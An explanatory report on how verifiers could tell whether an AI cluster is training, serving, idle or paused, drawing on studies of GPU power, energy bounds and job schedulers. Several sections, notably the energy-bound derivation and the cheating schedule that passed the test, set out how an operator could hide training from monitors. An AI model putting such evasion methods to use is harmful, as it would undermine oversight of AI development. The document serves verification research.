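# Telling an idle, paused or inference-serving AI cluster apart from one that is training

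## What training, serving, idling and pausing look like inside a cluster

An AI cluster is a group of servers, often thousands, connected by a fast network so they can work on one problem. Each server holds several graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. Developers use clusters mainly for training and inference. In training, a cluster runs a model on data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In inference, also called serving, it runs a finished model to answer users' requests, without changing the weights.

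The same GPUs can train models and serve them, so a developer that stops training a model will usually leave its cluster switched on. The machines may then stand idle, hold the suspended job, or serve customers. An outsider who wants to know whether training has stopped has to tell these states apart. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this kind of checking verification, meaning processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. How well it can work depends first on what the hardware does in each state.

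### One training step

During training, a cluster repeats the same step many thousands of times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes this step as Meta runs it on its largest clusters. Meta keeps several copies of the model, each spread over thousands of GPUs, and gives each copy its own batch of text.

In the forward pass, each copy runs its batch through the layers of the model and predicts every next token (a word or piece of a word). The backward pass starts from the errors in those predictions and goes back through the layers, computing each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the error. Both passes keep the GPUs' arithmetic units busy, along with the short links between neighbouring GPUs that share the work of a copy. During gradient synchronisation, GPUs that hold the same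 slice of the model in different copies send each other their gradients and add them up. This loads the network, and much of the arithmetic hardware has to wait for it to finish. Finally, in the optimiser update, each GPU applies the summed gradients to its own weights, which takes little arithmetic but reads and rewrites a lot of memory. After some steps, the GPUs also save their state to storage as a checkpoint, so that the run can resume from there after a crash.

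*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simplifies each training step to a high-power computation phase and a low-power communication phase, which alternate about once a second. The rate at which steps repeat, called the iteration cadence, varies a good deal between runs. The paper simulates runs with between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, whereas Salpekar and colleagues report ordinary steps of about 20 seconds at Meta's scale. The cadence also drifts within a run, because every step waits for the slowest GPU and one overheating chip or congested link therefore slows all the others. This waiting also makes thousands of GPUs speed up and slow down together, which is much of what an outside instrument might be able to detect.

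### Why training costs three times as much per token

Take one layer that multiplies its input x by a table of n weights, W, to give an output y = xW. For each token the forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2n operations. The backward pass needs two products of the same size. One gives the gradient of the error with respect to the input x, which the layer below needs in order to continue the calculation. The other gives the gradient with respect to the weights W, which the optimiser needs. Each costs another 2n, so that

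forward pass (2n) + backward pass (4n) = 6n operations per token.

Inference runs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per weight. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about four, so it needs about three times as many operations as inference. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, sets out this count, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the same total of six operations per weight for a language model. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations to process a token and about 420 billion to train on it.

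The ratio is a rule of thumb. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass takes close to twice as much compute as the forward pass for deep networks with large batches, and one to three times as much in other settings. The first layer has nothing below it, so it can skip one of the two products. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on less data, can also take less compute per token, because developers often freeze part of the model. In the runs reported in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, the frozen output layer needed only the gradient that passes through it. By the same count, a run that froze nearly every layer would take about 4n operations per token instead of 6n.

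*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the backward pass as a physical constraint on hiding training, since the extra operations consume energy whatever software runs them. But training takes three times as many operations as serving only when measured per token. A GPU training at full load processes fewer tokens than one serving at full load; it does not draw three times the power. An observer therefore cannot determine the ratio from power readings without knowing how many tokens were processed.

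### One served request

A request to a language model has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill the GPU reads all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, which loads the arithmetic units much as a forward pass in training does. Kimpson and colleagues describe prefill as brief, limited by computing speed, and higher in power than decode. In decode the model generates its answer one token at a time, with a separate forward pass for each. The GPU has to fetch the weights from memory on every pass and does relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast it generates tokens. *History Rhymes* (2025) makes the same point about text generation inside training systems.

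Serving software processes many requests together, adding new ones and removing finished ones at every decoding step. The amount of work per step varies as requests finish and users send new prompts. Separate copies of the model are not synchronised with one another, and serving has no equivalent of training's gradient synchronisation or optimiser update.

Memory use differs as well. During training, a GPU holds the weights, their gradients, the intermediate results of the forward pass and the optimiser's records. For Adam, a common optimiser, those records include two running averages (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*). In *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025), training a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights took up 58 gigabytes of GPU memory. In *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026), a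 finished model with about five times as many weights took up only 14.9 gigabytes when loaded for serving. But full GPU memory doesn't prove that a cluster is training, because serving software fills spare memory with stored results from the tokens it has already processed.

During reinforcement learning, a cluster spends much of its training run doing what looks like inference. The model generates answers, a checker or another model scores them, and the scores drive the weight updates. The model generates these answers with the same software that is used to serve customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes from 49% of step time in its own measurements to over 90% in others'.

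### Idle and paused

An idle GPU is powered on but has no job running. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) calls this state "deep idle" and distinguishes it from "execution-idle", in which a program stays loaded on the GPU but does almost nothing. It counts a GPU as execution-idle when its compute and memory activity stay below 5%, and its communication below one gigabyte per second, for at least five seconds. An L40S GPU in the study drew about 35 watts in deep idle and about 110 watts in execution-idle.

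Vadari found the same gap on the H100, a GPU with a rated maximum of 700 watts. The GPU drew 72 watts with no program and 122 watts once a program had opened a session on it, because the chip's clock then jumps from 345 to 1,980 megahertz and stays there. Filling up to 64 gigabytes of memory changed the draw by less than a watt, and the GPU drew the same power holding a real language model as holding blank data. Idle power can therefore show that a program is loaded, but little about which one. A suspended training job that still holds its GPUs should look the same on a power meter as a chat service waiting for requests.

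A paused run is a training job that its operator has suspended or saved to a checkpoint and can resume. What it leaves behind depends on how the operator pauses it. Clusters use a program called a job scheduler to decide which job runs on which machines, and the scheduler keeps a record of each. SchedMD's *Preemption*, part of the manual for the scheduler Slurm, lists several ways to take a job off its machines:

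- A suspended job stays in the servers' memory and can continue from where it was. The queue listing shows it with an S, where a running job has an R.
- A requeued job goes back into the queue as pending and has to start again, from a checkpoint if its program saved one.
- A cancelled job ends, though any checkpoint already on disk survives it.

Kubernetes, another system for running jobs, goes further when an operator suspends a job: it terminates the running processes, after a grace period in which the program may save its progress. It keeps the job's entry, which includes a "Suspended" condition and the time that condition last changed. Changing one setting resumes the job. The condition then changes to "False" but stays in the entry, so the record still shows that the job was paused.

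An operator can also empty the GPU without ending the program. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* describes a tool that blocks new work, lets submitted work finish, copies the GPU's memory into the server's main memory and releases the GPU. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the program then no longer appears in the list of processes on the GPU. An inspector who looked only at the GPU would find it empty, even though the whole job was still in the same server's main memory.

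A job can resume from main memory within seconds. Stoyanov and colleagues took 11 seconds to restore the GPU state of their 1.5-billion-weight model. Restoring the training of an 8-billion-weight model from disk took 39 seconds on one H100. Their method worked only within a single server at the time, so large runs depend on the checkpoints that the training program itself writes, and restarting from those is slower. *BootSeer* (2025) reports 3 minutes 13 seconds to reload the checkpoint of a job on 11,520 GPUs, and about 10 minutes for a job on fewer machines with a larger checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues put a complete restart at around 100,000 GPUs at up to 10 minutes, including about 200 seconds to re-establish the connections between GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports the slowest figure, an average of 33 minutes to load the checkpoint and the data on a cluster of 504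 GPUs.

An idle cluster may be training again in well under an hour, so a single inspection goes out of date quickly. A recent checkpoint doesn't show that the operator plans to resume training. Salpekar and colleagues expect a hardware or software failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, so any run of that size has to save its state often to avoid losing progress.

### Three questions about a stopped run

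Asking whether training has stopped can mean asking whether anything is running, whether the running job is training, or whether that job is the run that was supposed to stop. Each question needs different evidence.

Whether a cluster is running anything at all is the easiest question to answer. A GPU with no program running draws about a tenth of its rated power, so an idle cluster is hard to confuse with a busy one. But the answer helps only if the operator has promised to leave the machines unused.

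Rahman and Tajdari try to detect training with a classifier, a program that sorts activity into training and everything else. It uses telemetry, the readings that a GPU reports about itself, such as its power draw and memory use. Detecting training doesn't necessarily mean that the developer has broken its word, because companies routinely run small experiments and fine-tune finished models. In the data centre that Kimpson and colleagues simulate, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs continue in the background even when the operator is doing only what it declared. Their detector has to pick out one dominant run above that background.

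It is even harder to tell whether a particular run has stopped. Two runs of similar models on the same hardware can draw nearly the same power and produce nearly the same traffic, so a verifier can't distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one with these measurements. The forbidden run could also continue from a copied checkpoint in another building while the first cluster sits idle. Scher and Thiergart discuss a records-based method they call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, the verifier checks it, for instance by re-running part of the declared work, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. This requires much more access than metering power does.

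### The parties and their errors

The verifier is the outside party that checks what a cluster is doing. The operator runs the cluster and controls its software. Its declared work is what it says the cluster is doing. If the operator is honest, the verifier's mistakes come from permitted work that happens to resemble training. A concealing operator trains and reshapes its workload to avoid detection, which makes the verifier's job much harder. Scher and Thiergart assume that the concealing party may be a well-resourced state.

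How hard it is to detect hidden training depends on what the party hiding it controls. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer, who controls only its own programs on rented GPUs, from the hardware's owner, who controls all the software and could falsify the readings. Their method works against an owner only if the hardware prevents this tampering. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring power with a meter the operator doesn't control, but this reveals much less about what each GPU is doing.

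In either case the verifier reaches a verdict on each window, a stretch of measurement that lasts from seconds to minutes. The detection rate is the share of training windows that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted windows that it flags. If ten of 1,000 windows contain training, a test with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag nine of the ten training windows and about ten of the 990 permitted ones. More than half of the 19 alarms are false, although both rates sound good. With five-minute windows the verifier reaches 288 verdicts a day, so an operator that never trains would still set off about three alarms daily.

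A verifier can raise the detection rate by flagging more readily, but that also raises the false-alarm rate, so neither rate means much without the other. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator using their classifier to look for secret training would accept extra false alarms to miss as little as possible, while a cloud company would demand stronger evidence before flagging a paying customer.

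## What total energy use can and cannot reveal

Every operation on a chip uses some energy, so the electricity a cluster consumes should limit how much it can have computed. The verifier can measure that electricity with its own meter on the power feed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses counting a data centre's operations by multiplying the energy used by the number of operations its chips perform per joule (one watt for one second). But outsiders don't know the number of operations per joule. An honest operator may be unable to account for all the computation attributed to it if the verifier assumes too high a figure, while too low a figure lets an operator that is hiding work do more than it declares.

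Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra work could have run in the same window as the declared work without making the energy total look suspicious. They assume that the verifier has a meter the operator can't tamper with, and that other checks have confirmed that the declared work really ran. The operator controls everything else about the machine. The amount of extra work matters most for rules that set a threshold on computation, such as the US executive order that for a time required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

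### From power to operations

A chip draws dynamic power when its transistors switch, and static power whether or not it is computing. Because of the static part, as *Energy Calculus* (2026) points out, a GPU at 10% utilisation draws more than 10% of its peak power. Kimpson and colleagues write the total as

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead, or P = r·F + P₀.

The overhead P₀ covers leakage, cooling and everything else that doesn't depend on the amount of arithmetic. The operator can change both r and P₀, so the verifier can't find the number of operations just by subtracting the overhead and dividing by r.

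The reason lies in how a chip spends energy. Its dynamic power is α·C·V²·f, where f is the clock frequency, V the supply voltage, C the electrical capacitance of the circuits, and α the fraction of that capacitance that switches in a given clock cycle. A chip that completes N operations per cycle performs N·f operations a second. Dividing power by operations gives

r = α·C·V² / N.

The clock frequency cancels out, so running more slowly doesn't in itself reduce the energy per operation. But it usually allows a lower voltage, and that energy falls with the square of the voltage.

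Kimpson and colleagues measured how much r can vary on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. They ran the same matrix multiplication, with the same number of operations, in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. Number format had the largest effect. Switching from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, which need less circuitry per multiplication, cut the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Data values changed it by a factor of 1.88, and keeping the data close to the arithmetic units instead of fetching it from main GPU memory changed it by only 4%. They couldn't set the clock on their machine, so they used chip physics to estimate that voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. The measured energy varied 25-fold, from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

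The data affects how much power a GPU draws, even when the number of multiplications is the same, because a transistor uses most of its energy when it changes state and multiplying zeros causes few such changes. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that power on an A100 varied by up to 67% for the same algorithm and matrix size. Timing the work doesn't reliably reveal the difference. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which reviews this evidence, the random matrices that drew 67% more power ran about 4% slower, while Gregersen and colleagues (2024) found power changes of nearly 40% and, in their main A100 tests, no consistent change in running time.

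Very different workloads can produce the same power reading. If a GPU draws 200 watts above its overhead, it could be performing 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each, or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each. A more precise meter would not help distinguish the two.

### Deriving the bound

Over one window, the energy on the meter is the sum of three amounts:

E = r_declared × declared operations + r_hidden × hidden operations + overhead energy.

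The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared but not what each one cost. An honest operator might have run its declared work at the highest plausible cost per operation, r_high, with the highest plausible overhead. The verifier therefore has to accept any total up to that level, or it will accuse honest operators. A concealing operator might have run the same declared work at the lowest cost, r_low, with the lowest overhead, and it can spend the difference on hidden work:

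hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead range] / r_hidden.

Kimpson and colleagues divide both sides by the machine's capacity so that the result doesn't depend on the length of the window. Capacity is the number of operations the machine could perform in the window at its published peak speed in the declared number format. The energy limit on hidden work then becomes s·h + b, where h is the declared utilisation, the share of capacity used by the declared work. This limit rises with h because the energy used by each declared operation is uncertain, so more hidden work could go undetected when more operations are declared.

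Hidden work also has to fit on the machine. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the window, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the remaining time has room for (1 − h)·γ. This capacity limit falls as h grows, since a busier machine has less time to spare. Hidden work must satisfy both limits, so the bound is the smaller one:

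β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses | The operator chooses it |
| s | Uncertainty in the cost of a declared operation, divided by the cost of a hidden one | (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14 |
| b | Uncertainty in the overhead, divided by the power needed to run hidden work at full capacity | 41.2 / 159 = 0.26 |
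| γ | Peak speed of the hidden work's number format, divided by that of the declared one | 624 / 312 = 2 |

The A100 values are for declared work in 16-bit numbers and hidden work in 8-bit integers. In the 16-bit tests, each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. To estimate the energy used by hidden work, Kimpson and colleagues ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window and added more and more hidden multiplications. Total energy rose by 0.53 picojoules per 8-bit operation, and they used the lower end of the statistical margin, 0.51. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a higher figure, because it would have attributed to the hidden work some of the power that the GPU draws anyway. The 159 watts under b is 0.51 picojoules times the A100's published 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations a second.

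A verifier has to plan for the utilisation that allows the most hidden work, which is where the rising limit meets the falling one:

2.14h + 0.26 = 2(1 − h), so h = 1.74 / 4.14 = 0.42, and β = 2 × 0.58 = 1.16.

A value above 1 means the meter can't rule out more hidden operations than the machine could have performed in the entire window in the declared format. This is possible because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as operations in that format. The declared work fills 42% of the window, so hidden 8-bit work in the other 58% could total 116% of the operations that would fit in the whole window in the declared format.

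Above 42% utilisation, the capacity limit is lower than the energy limit, so the energy total rules out no work that the machine could have fitted. Energy measurements therefore constrain an operator much more when it has declared little or no work than when it has declared a busy serving cluster.

### Recognising an idle machine

The overhead range in this calculation comes from an A100 that was doing no work. Kimpson and colleagues took 25 readings in five states: before any program had started, with a program loaded, with its data also in memory, straight after a heavy calculation, and after a minute's rest. The lowest reading was 62.9 watts, on the cold GPU. The highest was 96.2 watts, just after the heavy calculation, and the draw fell to 76.5 watts over the next four readings. A 5% measurement error in each direction widens the range to 59.8–101.0 watts, a spread of 41.2 watts.

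A100s idle at different power levels. Vadari measured one at 53.7 watts with no program loaded and 80.0 watts with a program loaded, but a second A100 drew about 105 watts with a program loaded. Lei and colleagues left a GPU loaded but inactive for 2,048 seconds, about 34 minutes, and its power was still raised at the end. A verifier therefore can't tell from a 100-watt reading alone whether an A100 is idle. It would also need a baseline for each GPU and some knowledge of what the GPU had just been doing.

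When an operator has declared a machine idle, h is 0, so the formula's bound on the work this uncertainty could hide is b, or 26% of capacity. That figure assumes each hidden operation uses only as much energy as multiplying zeros in 8-bit integers, which accomplishes nothing. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, the lowest figure that Kimpson and colleagues assign to a real language-model layer, the same 41.2 watts would power about 5% of capacity. The high reading after a heavy calculation also fades quickly, so a verifier who averages over a longer period could probably assume a narrower range. An operator could therefore hide a little computation on a supposedly idle GPU, but not full-speed training.

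### A schedule that passed the test

The bound of 1.16 assumes that every unknown takes its worst value at once, which may not be possible in any real schedule. To find out how much computation could be hidden in practice, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs on another A100. Both runs did the same declared work in a ten-second window. The honest run used a version of the work that needed more energy and then stood idle, while the cheating run used a version that needed less and put the saved energy into hidden calculations. The cheating run passed if its total energy stayed below the average for honest runs plus three standard deviations.

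With declared work at 10% of capacity, the cheating run hid another 19% and still used slightly less energy than the honest run, at 1,279 joules against 1,291. It hid 29% when 15% was declared and 41% when 21.6% was declared, so in each case it performed nearly twice as many hidden operations as declared ones. In the last case, the repeat that used the most energy stayed below the alarm threshold by only 0.86% of the honest average.

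The bound at that utilisation is 0.72, and the schedule reached a little over half of it. It fell short partly because no run reached the extremes of energy use, and partly because real programs run below a chip's published peak speed. With the speeds the team measured, γ drops from 2 to 1.25 and the worst case from 1.16 to 0.91. Above about 24% declared utilisation, the team's hidden work no longer fitted into the window.

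Together, the results indicate that when the declared number format is also confirmed, an energy meter could at worst miss between 0.41 and 1.16 of a machine's worth of computation. The lower figure is solid evidence that energy totals can miss a lot of arithmetic, but not that an operator could hide that much training. The hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. In the same team's tests, useful model computation used about five times as much energy per operation, so the same energy would have covered about a fifth as many operations.

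### What else the verifier would need to know

The figure of 1.16 already assumes that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues then add further information and assumptions, each on top of the last:

1. The verifier learns the clock speed and where the declared work keeps its data. This removes the uncertainty about voltage. They give no value for this step, because they couldn't vary the clock and because no method of checking it is ready to use. The candidates are a reading that the GPU itself certifies, a rule that locks the clock, and an antenna beside the rack that picks up the clock's radio emissions.
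2. The verifier repeats the declared work on machines of its own to find the energy cost of each operation. The uncertainty about that cost shrinks from 1.09 picojoules per operation to whatever difference remains between the two sets of hardware. With an assumed difference of 0.05 picojoules, the bound falls to 0.34.
3. The verifier assumes that the hidden work resembles real AI computation. The team ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on real text in two configurations. The cheaper one cost at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, which brings the bound down to 0.071.
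4. The verifier rules out the overhead of a cold GPU, since a machine that has been working all through the window can't be in that state. The overhead range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 watts, and the bound falls to 0.059.

Re-running the work lowers the bound substantially only if the verifier knows the clock and voltage at which the original work ran. Otherwise the operator may have used a different voltage from the verifier's, and the bound stays at about 1. The largest practical gain in the list therefore depends on a clock measurement that nobody can yet make reliably. The bound also depends on the assumed hardware difference. Three more A100s of the same model agreed with the first to within 2–3%, which would put the bound at 0.29 to 0.32, but a difference of 0.2 picojoules between different makes of hardware would raise it to about 0.54.

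The third step is an assumption about the operator's purpose. Kimpson and colleagues present it as a case study and don't claim that all useful computation uses as much energy as their two examples. They also try a milder assumption, that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers because training a leading model in 8-bit integers isn't practical. This lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-running, and from 0.34 to 0.23 with it.

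Most of what remains at the bottom of the list is uncertainty about overhead. If a trusted instrument on site measured the overhead directly, the bound would fall further, to 0.030. Even 0.059 would be sizeable across a large cluster, equivalent to about 590 GPUs working at full capacity if it applied equally to each of 10,000 GPUs. But an operator with many GPUs can choose how to spread declared work among them, and Kimpson and colleagues haven't shown that the bound applies equally to each one. They leave the calculation for a whole facility as an open problem.

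### How far the numbers carry

All of these measurements come from A100s, and newer chips could make it easier for an operator to hide training. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025) measured the B200, a later NVIDIA GPU, at 1,930 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 7,700 trillion with 4-bit ones. That would make γ about 4. They also describe these short formats as an option for large-scale training, so it is less safe to assume that hidden training must use 16 bits. β for the B200 will remain unknown until someone also measures the chip's energy use.

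The declared work was also unlike much of what a serving cluster does. Kimpson and colleagues used large matrix multiplications, which are limited by arithmetic speed, so the location of the data hardly mattered. They expect it to matter much more for work limited by memory speed. Text generation usually is, so the energy used by a declared operation could be considerably more uncertain on a cluster whose operator says it is serving customers.

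The energy readings came from a counter on the GPU, whereas a real verifier would use an external meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's counter, so the team used the 5% error NVIDIA gives for much older chips. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang and Adámek, 2023) found that the power sensor on the A100 and H100 samples only 25% of the running time, but it isn't documented whether the energy counter has the same gaps. An external meter would avoid any such gaps but would also include the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which widens the overhead range. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the trade-off. A few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to estimate and subtract what all the other equipment uses. Measuring the GPUs alone is more exact but may mean altering the design of every server.

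The bound may overstate what an operator can hide, since it combines extremes that might never occur together. It may also be too low, because the tests kept the clock within about 3% of one speed, while a real operator could choose a voltage that reduces the energy its work takes.

### How much, and what kind

The calculation uses only the total energy for the window and ignores how power rose and fell within it. Hidden operations count the same towards β whether they train a model, serve customers or multiply zeros. Recognising training by the regular rhythm of its steps requires the full power trace. In their separate simulation of a whole data centre, Kimpson and colleagues note that where an operator is allowed to do some training, this rhythm can show that a run exists, but judging the run's size requires the energy total. That judgement is subject to all the looseness described here.

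The difference matters when an operator has promised to stop training but may continue serving. The bound covers work added to the declared work, and is valid only if the declared work ran. An operator that declared a day of serving but instead trained a model, using about the same number of operations, could use a plausible amount of energy. To detect this, the verifier would have to check the declaration, for instance by re-running samples of the recorded work, or find evidence of what kind of computation the machines were doing.

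## Power measurements from working data centres

Second-to-second changes in a cluster's power might show what kind of work it did, which energy totals can't. In *POLCA*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) compared these changes in training and serving at Azure, Microsoft's cloud division. They wanted to know whether Azure could run more servers on its existing power supplies, so they looked at whole production clusters and expressed each reading as a share of provisioned power, the amount a data centre sets aside for the machines.

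Training clusters peaked at 97% of provisioned power and serving clusters at 79%. The largest jump within two seconds was 37.5% of provisioned power in training and 9% in serving. Over 40 seconds, serving power jumped by no more than 11.8%. Training power swung every few seconds, whereas serving power followed a daily cycle as users came and went. The 37.5% is a maximum, so typical swings may have been smaller. Microsoft kept the absolute power figures confidential. The paper is inconsistent about how much spare capacity training left. Its introduction says about 10%, but a peak of 97% leaves only 3%.

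The team then ran models on single servers with eight A100 GPUs and measured the power ten times a second. One training step of RoBERTa, a small language model, took about a second. Power dipped slightly between the forward and backward passes and fell further at the end of the step, when the GPUs waited for one another. At that point the GPUs still drew 75% of their rated power with RoBERTa, but 50% with GPT-NeoX and 20%, the idle level, with Flan-T5. So some training runs produce much weaker power swings than others.

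In the team's tests, serving GPUs also had power peaks, often briefly exceeding their rated maximum while reading a prompt. But users send their prompts at different times, so these peaks largely average out across a cluster. If N servers each vary independently by σ watts (one standard deviation), their total varies by √N·σ. If they all vary together, as in a training job, the total varies by N·σ. For 10,000 servers, that is 100σ for serving and 10,000σ for training.

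*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates how large the swing could become. An H100 that draws 700 watts while computing and about 100 watts while waiting varies by 600 watts, or 667 watts at the grid connection once power-supply losses are included. With 100,000 GPUs in step, the total swing is 66.7 megawatts. If computation takes up 80% of each step, the part of the swing that repeats exactly once per step has an amplitude of

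(2/π) × sin(0.8π) × 66.7 ≈ 25 megawatts.

The rest appears at multiples of that frequency. This estimate assumes that every GPU drops to idle between steps, but many didn't in the Azure tests. Still, Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes repeated fluctuations across whole facilities as a well-documented effect of training, and reports that inference causes nothing similar.

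### Power levels overlap

The amount of power a machine draws is a much weaker clue than the swings in that power. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, 2024). The manufacturer rated the server at 10.2 kilowatts. It drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and typically 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model with 13 billion weights.

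Training an image classifier took less power. The server drew 4.68 kilowatts with batches of 512 images and 6.26 kilowatts with batches of 4,096, which kept the GPUs busier. A verifier who expected all training to run near the rated maximum would miss the first run, which drew 46% of that maximum. The team recorded power only once a minute, so the data can't show any swings within a training step.

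Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured power ten times a second at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, also in the United States. Each server had four H100s and two ordinary processors, together rated at 3.52 kilowatts. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight language model began with about three minutes of loading, then power varied rapidly as computation alternated with communication. Training an image generator on 16 servers produced a wider range, from about 12 to 48 kilowatts. The swings were largest while the run was testing the model by generating images, which does not change the model's weights.

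The same team served a 70-billion-parameter model on one server. Power levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts once the server was handling 25 requests a second. A server busy with inference can therefore draw as much power as one that is training.

| Source | What the figures describe | Idle | Serving | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Peak of production clusters, as a share of provisioned power | – | 79% | 97% |
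| Latif and colleagues | Median for one server, as a share of rated power | 18% | – | 46–78% |
| Vercellino and colleagues | Power per server, as a share of rated power | 12% | about 80% when busy | 21–85% within one run |
| Vercellino and colleagues | Peak of a simulated site, as a share of rated power | – | 80% | 73% |

The last row comes from a simulation in which Vercellino and colleagues scaled their measurements up to whole sites. Serving peaked higher than training, the reverse of what Microsoft found. The simulated training site ran thousands of small, unsynchronised jobs a day, whereas Microsoft's training clusters ran large synchronised jobs whose peaks coincided. Whether training or serving uses more power therefore depends on the jobs and on how full the site is.

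A daily cycle doesn't show whether a cluster is training either. The simulated training site became busier after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m., because researchers submit jobs during the working day. Vercellino and colleagues based that timing on job records from a Shanghai laboratory that develops AI models. When they raised average utilisation to 80%, the daily pattern faded at both sites because most machines were busy around the clock.

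### Batch inference, reinforcement learning and paused runs

Operators also run inference in batches, working through a fixed set of prompts with no user waiting. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests on a single server, the server reached full power within seconds and levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts once it had roughly 325 prompts to process. Some runs had pronounced dips in power. The tests lasted between 10 and 85 seconds, so they don't show how the power draw of a large batch job would vary over several hours. But such a job need not follow users' waking hours, and an honest operator running one overnight could have a power curve much like that of a steadily busy training site.

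Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of the run is spent generating answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) breaks down the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of openly released language models. During reinforcement learning, the H100s that generated answers drew about 600 watts each. Those that updated the weights averaged 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers. For the larger reasoning model, generation used 87% of the energy of the final training stages.

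The two groups worked asynchronously, so the generating GPUs didn't have to stop for each weight update. On a site's power meter, such a run might look like a busy chat service beside some nearly idle machines. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the stages of each update, from generating answers to copying the new weights back to the generating software, can draw different amounts of power. If all the GPUs moved through those stages together, the site's power could rise and fall with each update, leaving a clearer pattern.

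Power measurements also provide little information about a paused run. Across 10,000 H100s, the extra power that Vadari measured for a loaded but inactive program would add up to half a megawatt. That is enough to suggest that the machines have something loaded, but not to show whether it is a suspended job or an idle serving program. If the operator saves the run to disk and releases the GPUs, the extra power draw disappears.

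Researchers have had few detailed power records. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of recordings from fine-tuning and inference, notes that the traces behind earlier studies are usually isolated or unpublished. Companies often publish normalised figures instead, as Microsoft did. A detector built from public data may therefore be based on little data from the work that the largest clusters do.

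### Power smoothing

The synchronised power swings that are the clearest sign of training are also a problem for the electricity grid, and data centres have started to remove them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, analysed the power use of a large production training job and found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Power plants and long transmission lines have natural frequencies in the same range, so regular swings from a training cluster could build up into larger oscillations. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida, with power swings of about 200 megawatts, caused an oscillation across the grid that stopped only when operators disconnected the unit.

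Utilities can limit how quickly a data centre's demand changes, how far it varies over short periods and how much of the variation falls at sensitive frequencies. Choukse and colleagues describe three ways to comply. Software can run throwaway calculations whenever a GPU would otherwise be waiting. Microsoft's version, Firefly, checked activity every millisecond and slowed training by less than 5%. A feature of NVIDIA's GB200 hardware keeps each GPU's power above a minimum, limits how fast it can change and holds it at the minimum for a set time after work stops. Finally, batteries or other storage in the racks can charge during the low-power part of each training step and discharge during the high-power part, which avoids wasting energy on throwaway calculations.

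The GB200 feature reduces the swings but doesn't eliminate them. Its highest floor is 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can still reach 110%, which leaves a range of at least 20% of rated power. Without smoothing, a GPU that had the same peaks and dropped to 20% between steps would vary by 90%, so by this estimate smoothing would remove slightly over three quarters of the swing. The remaining variation could still follow the rhythm of the training steps, and a sensitive meter might detect it. In a simulation based on the production trace, the 90% floor raised energy use by 10.5%.

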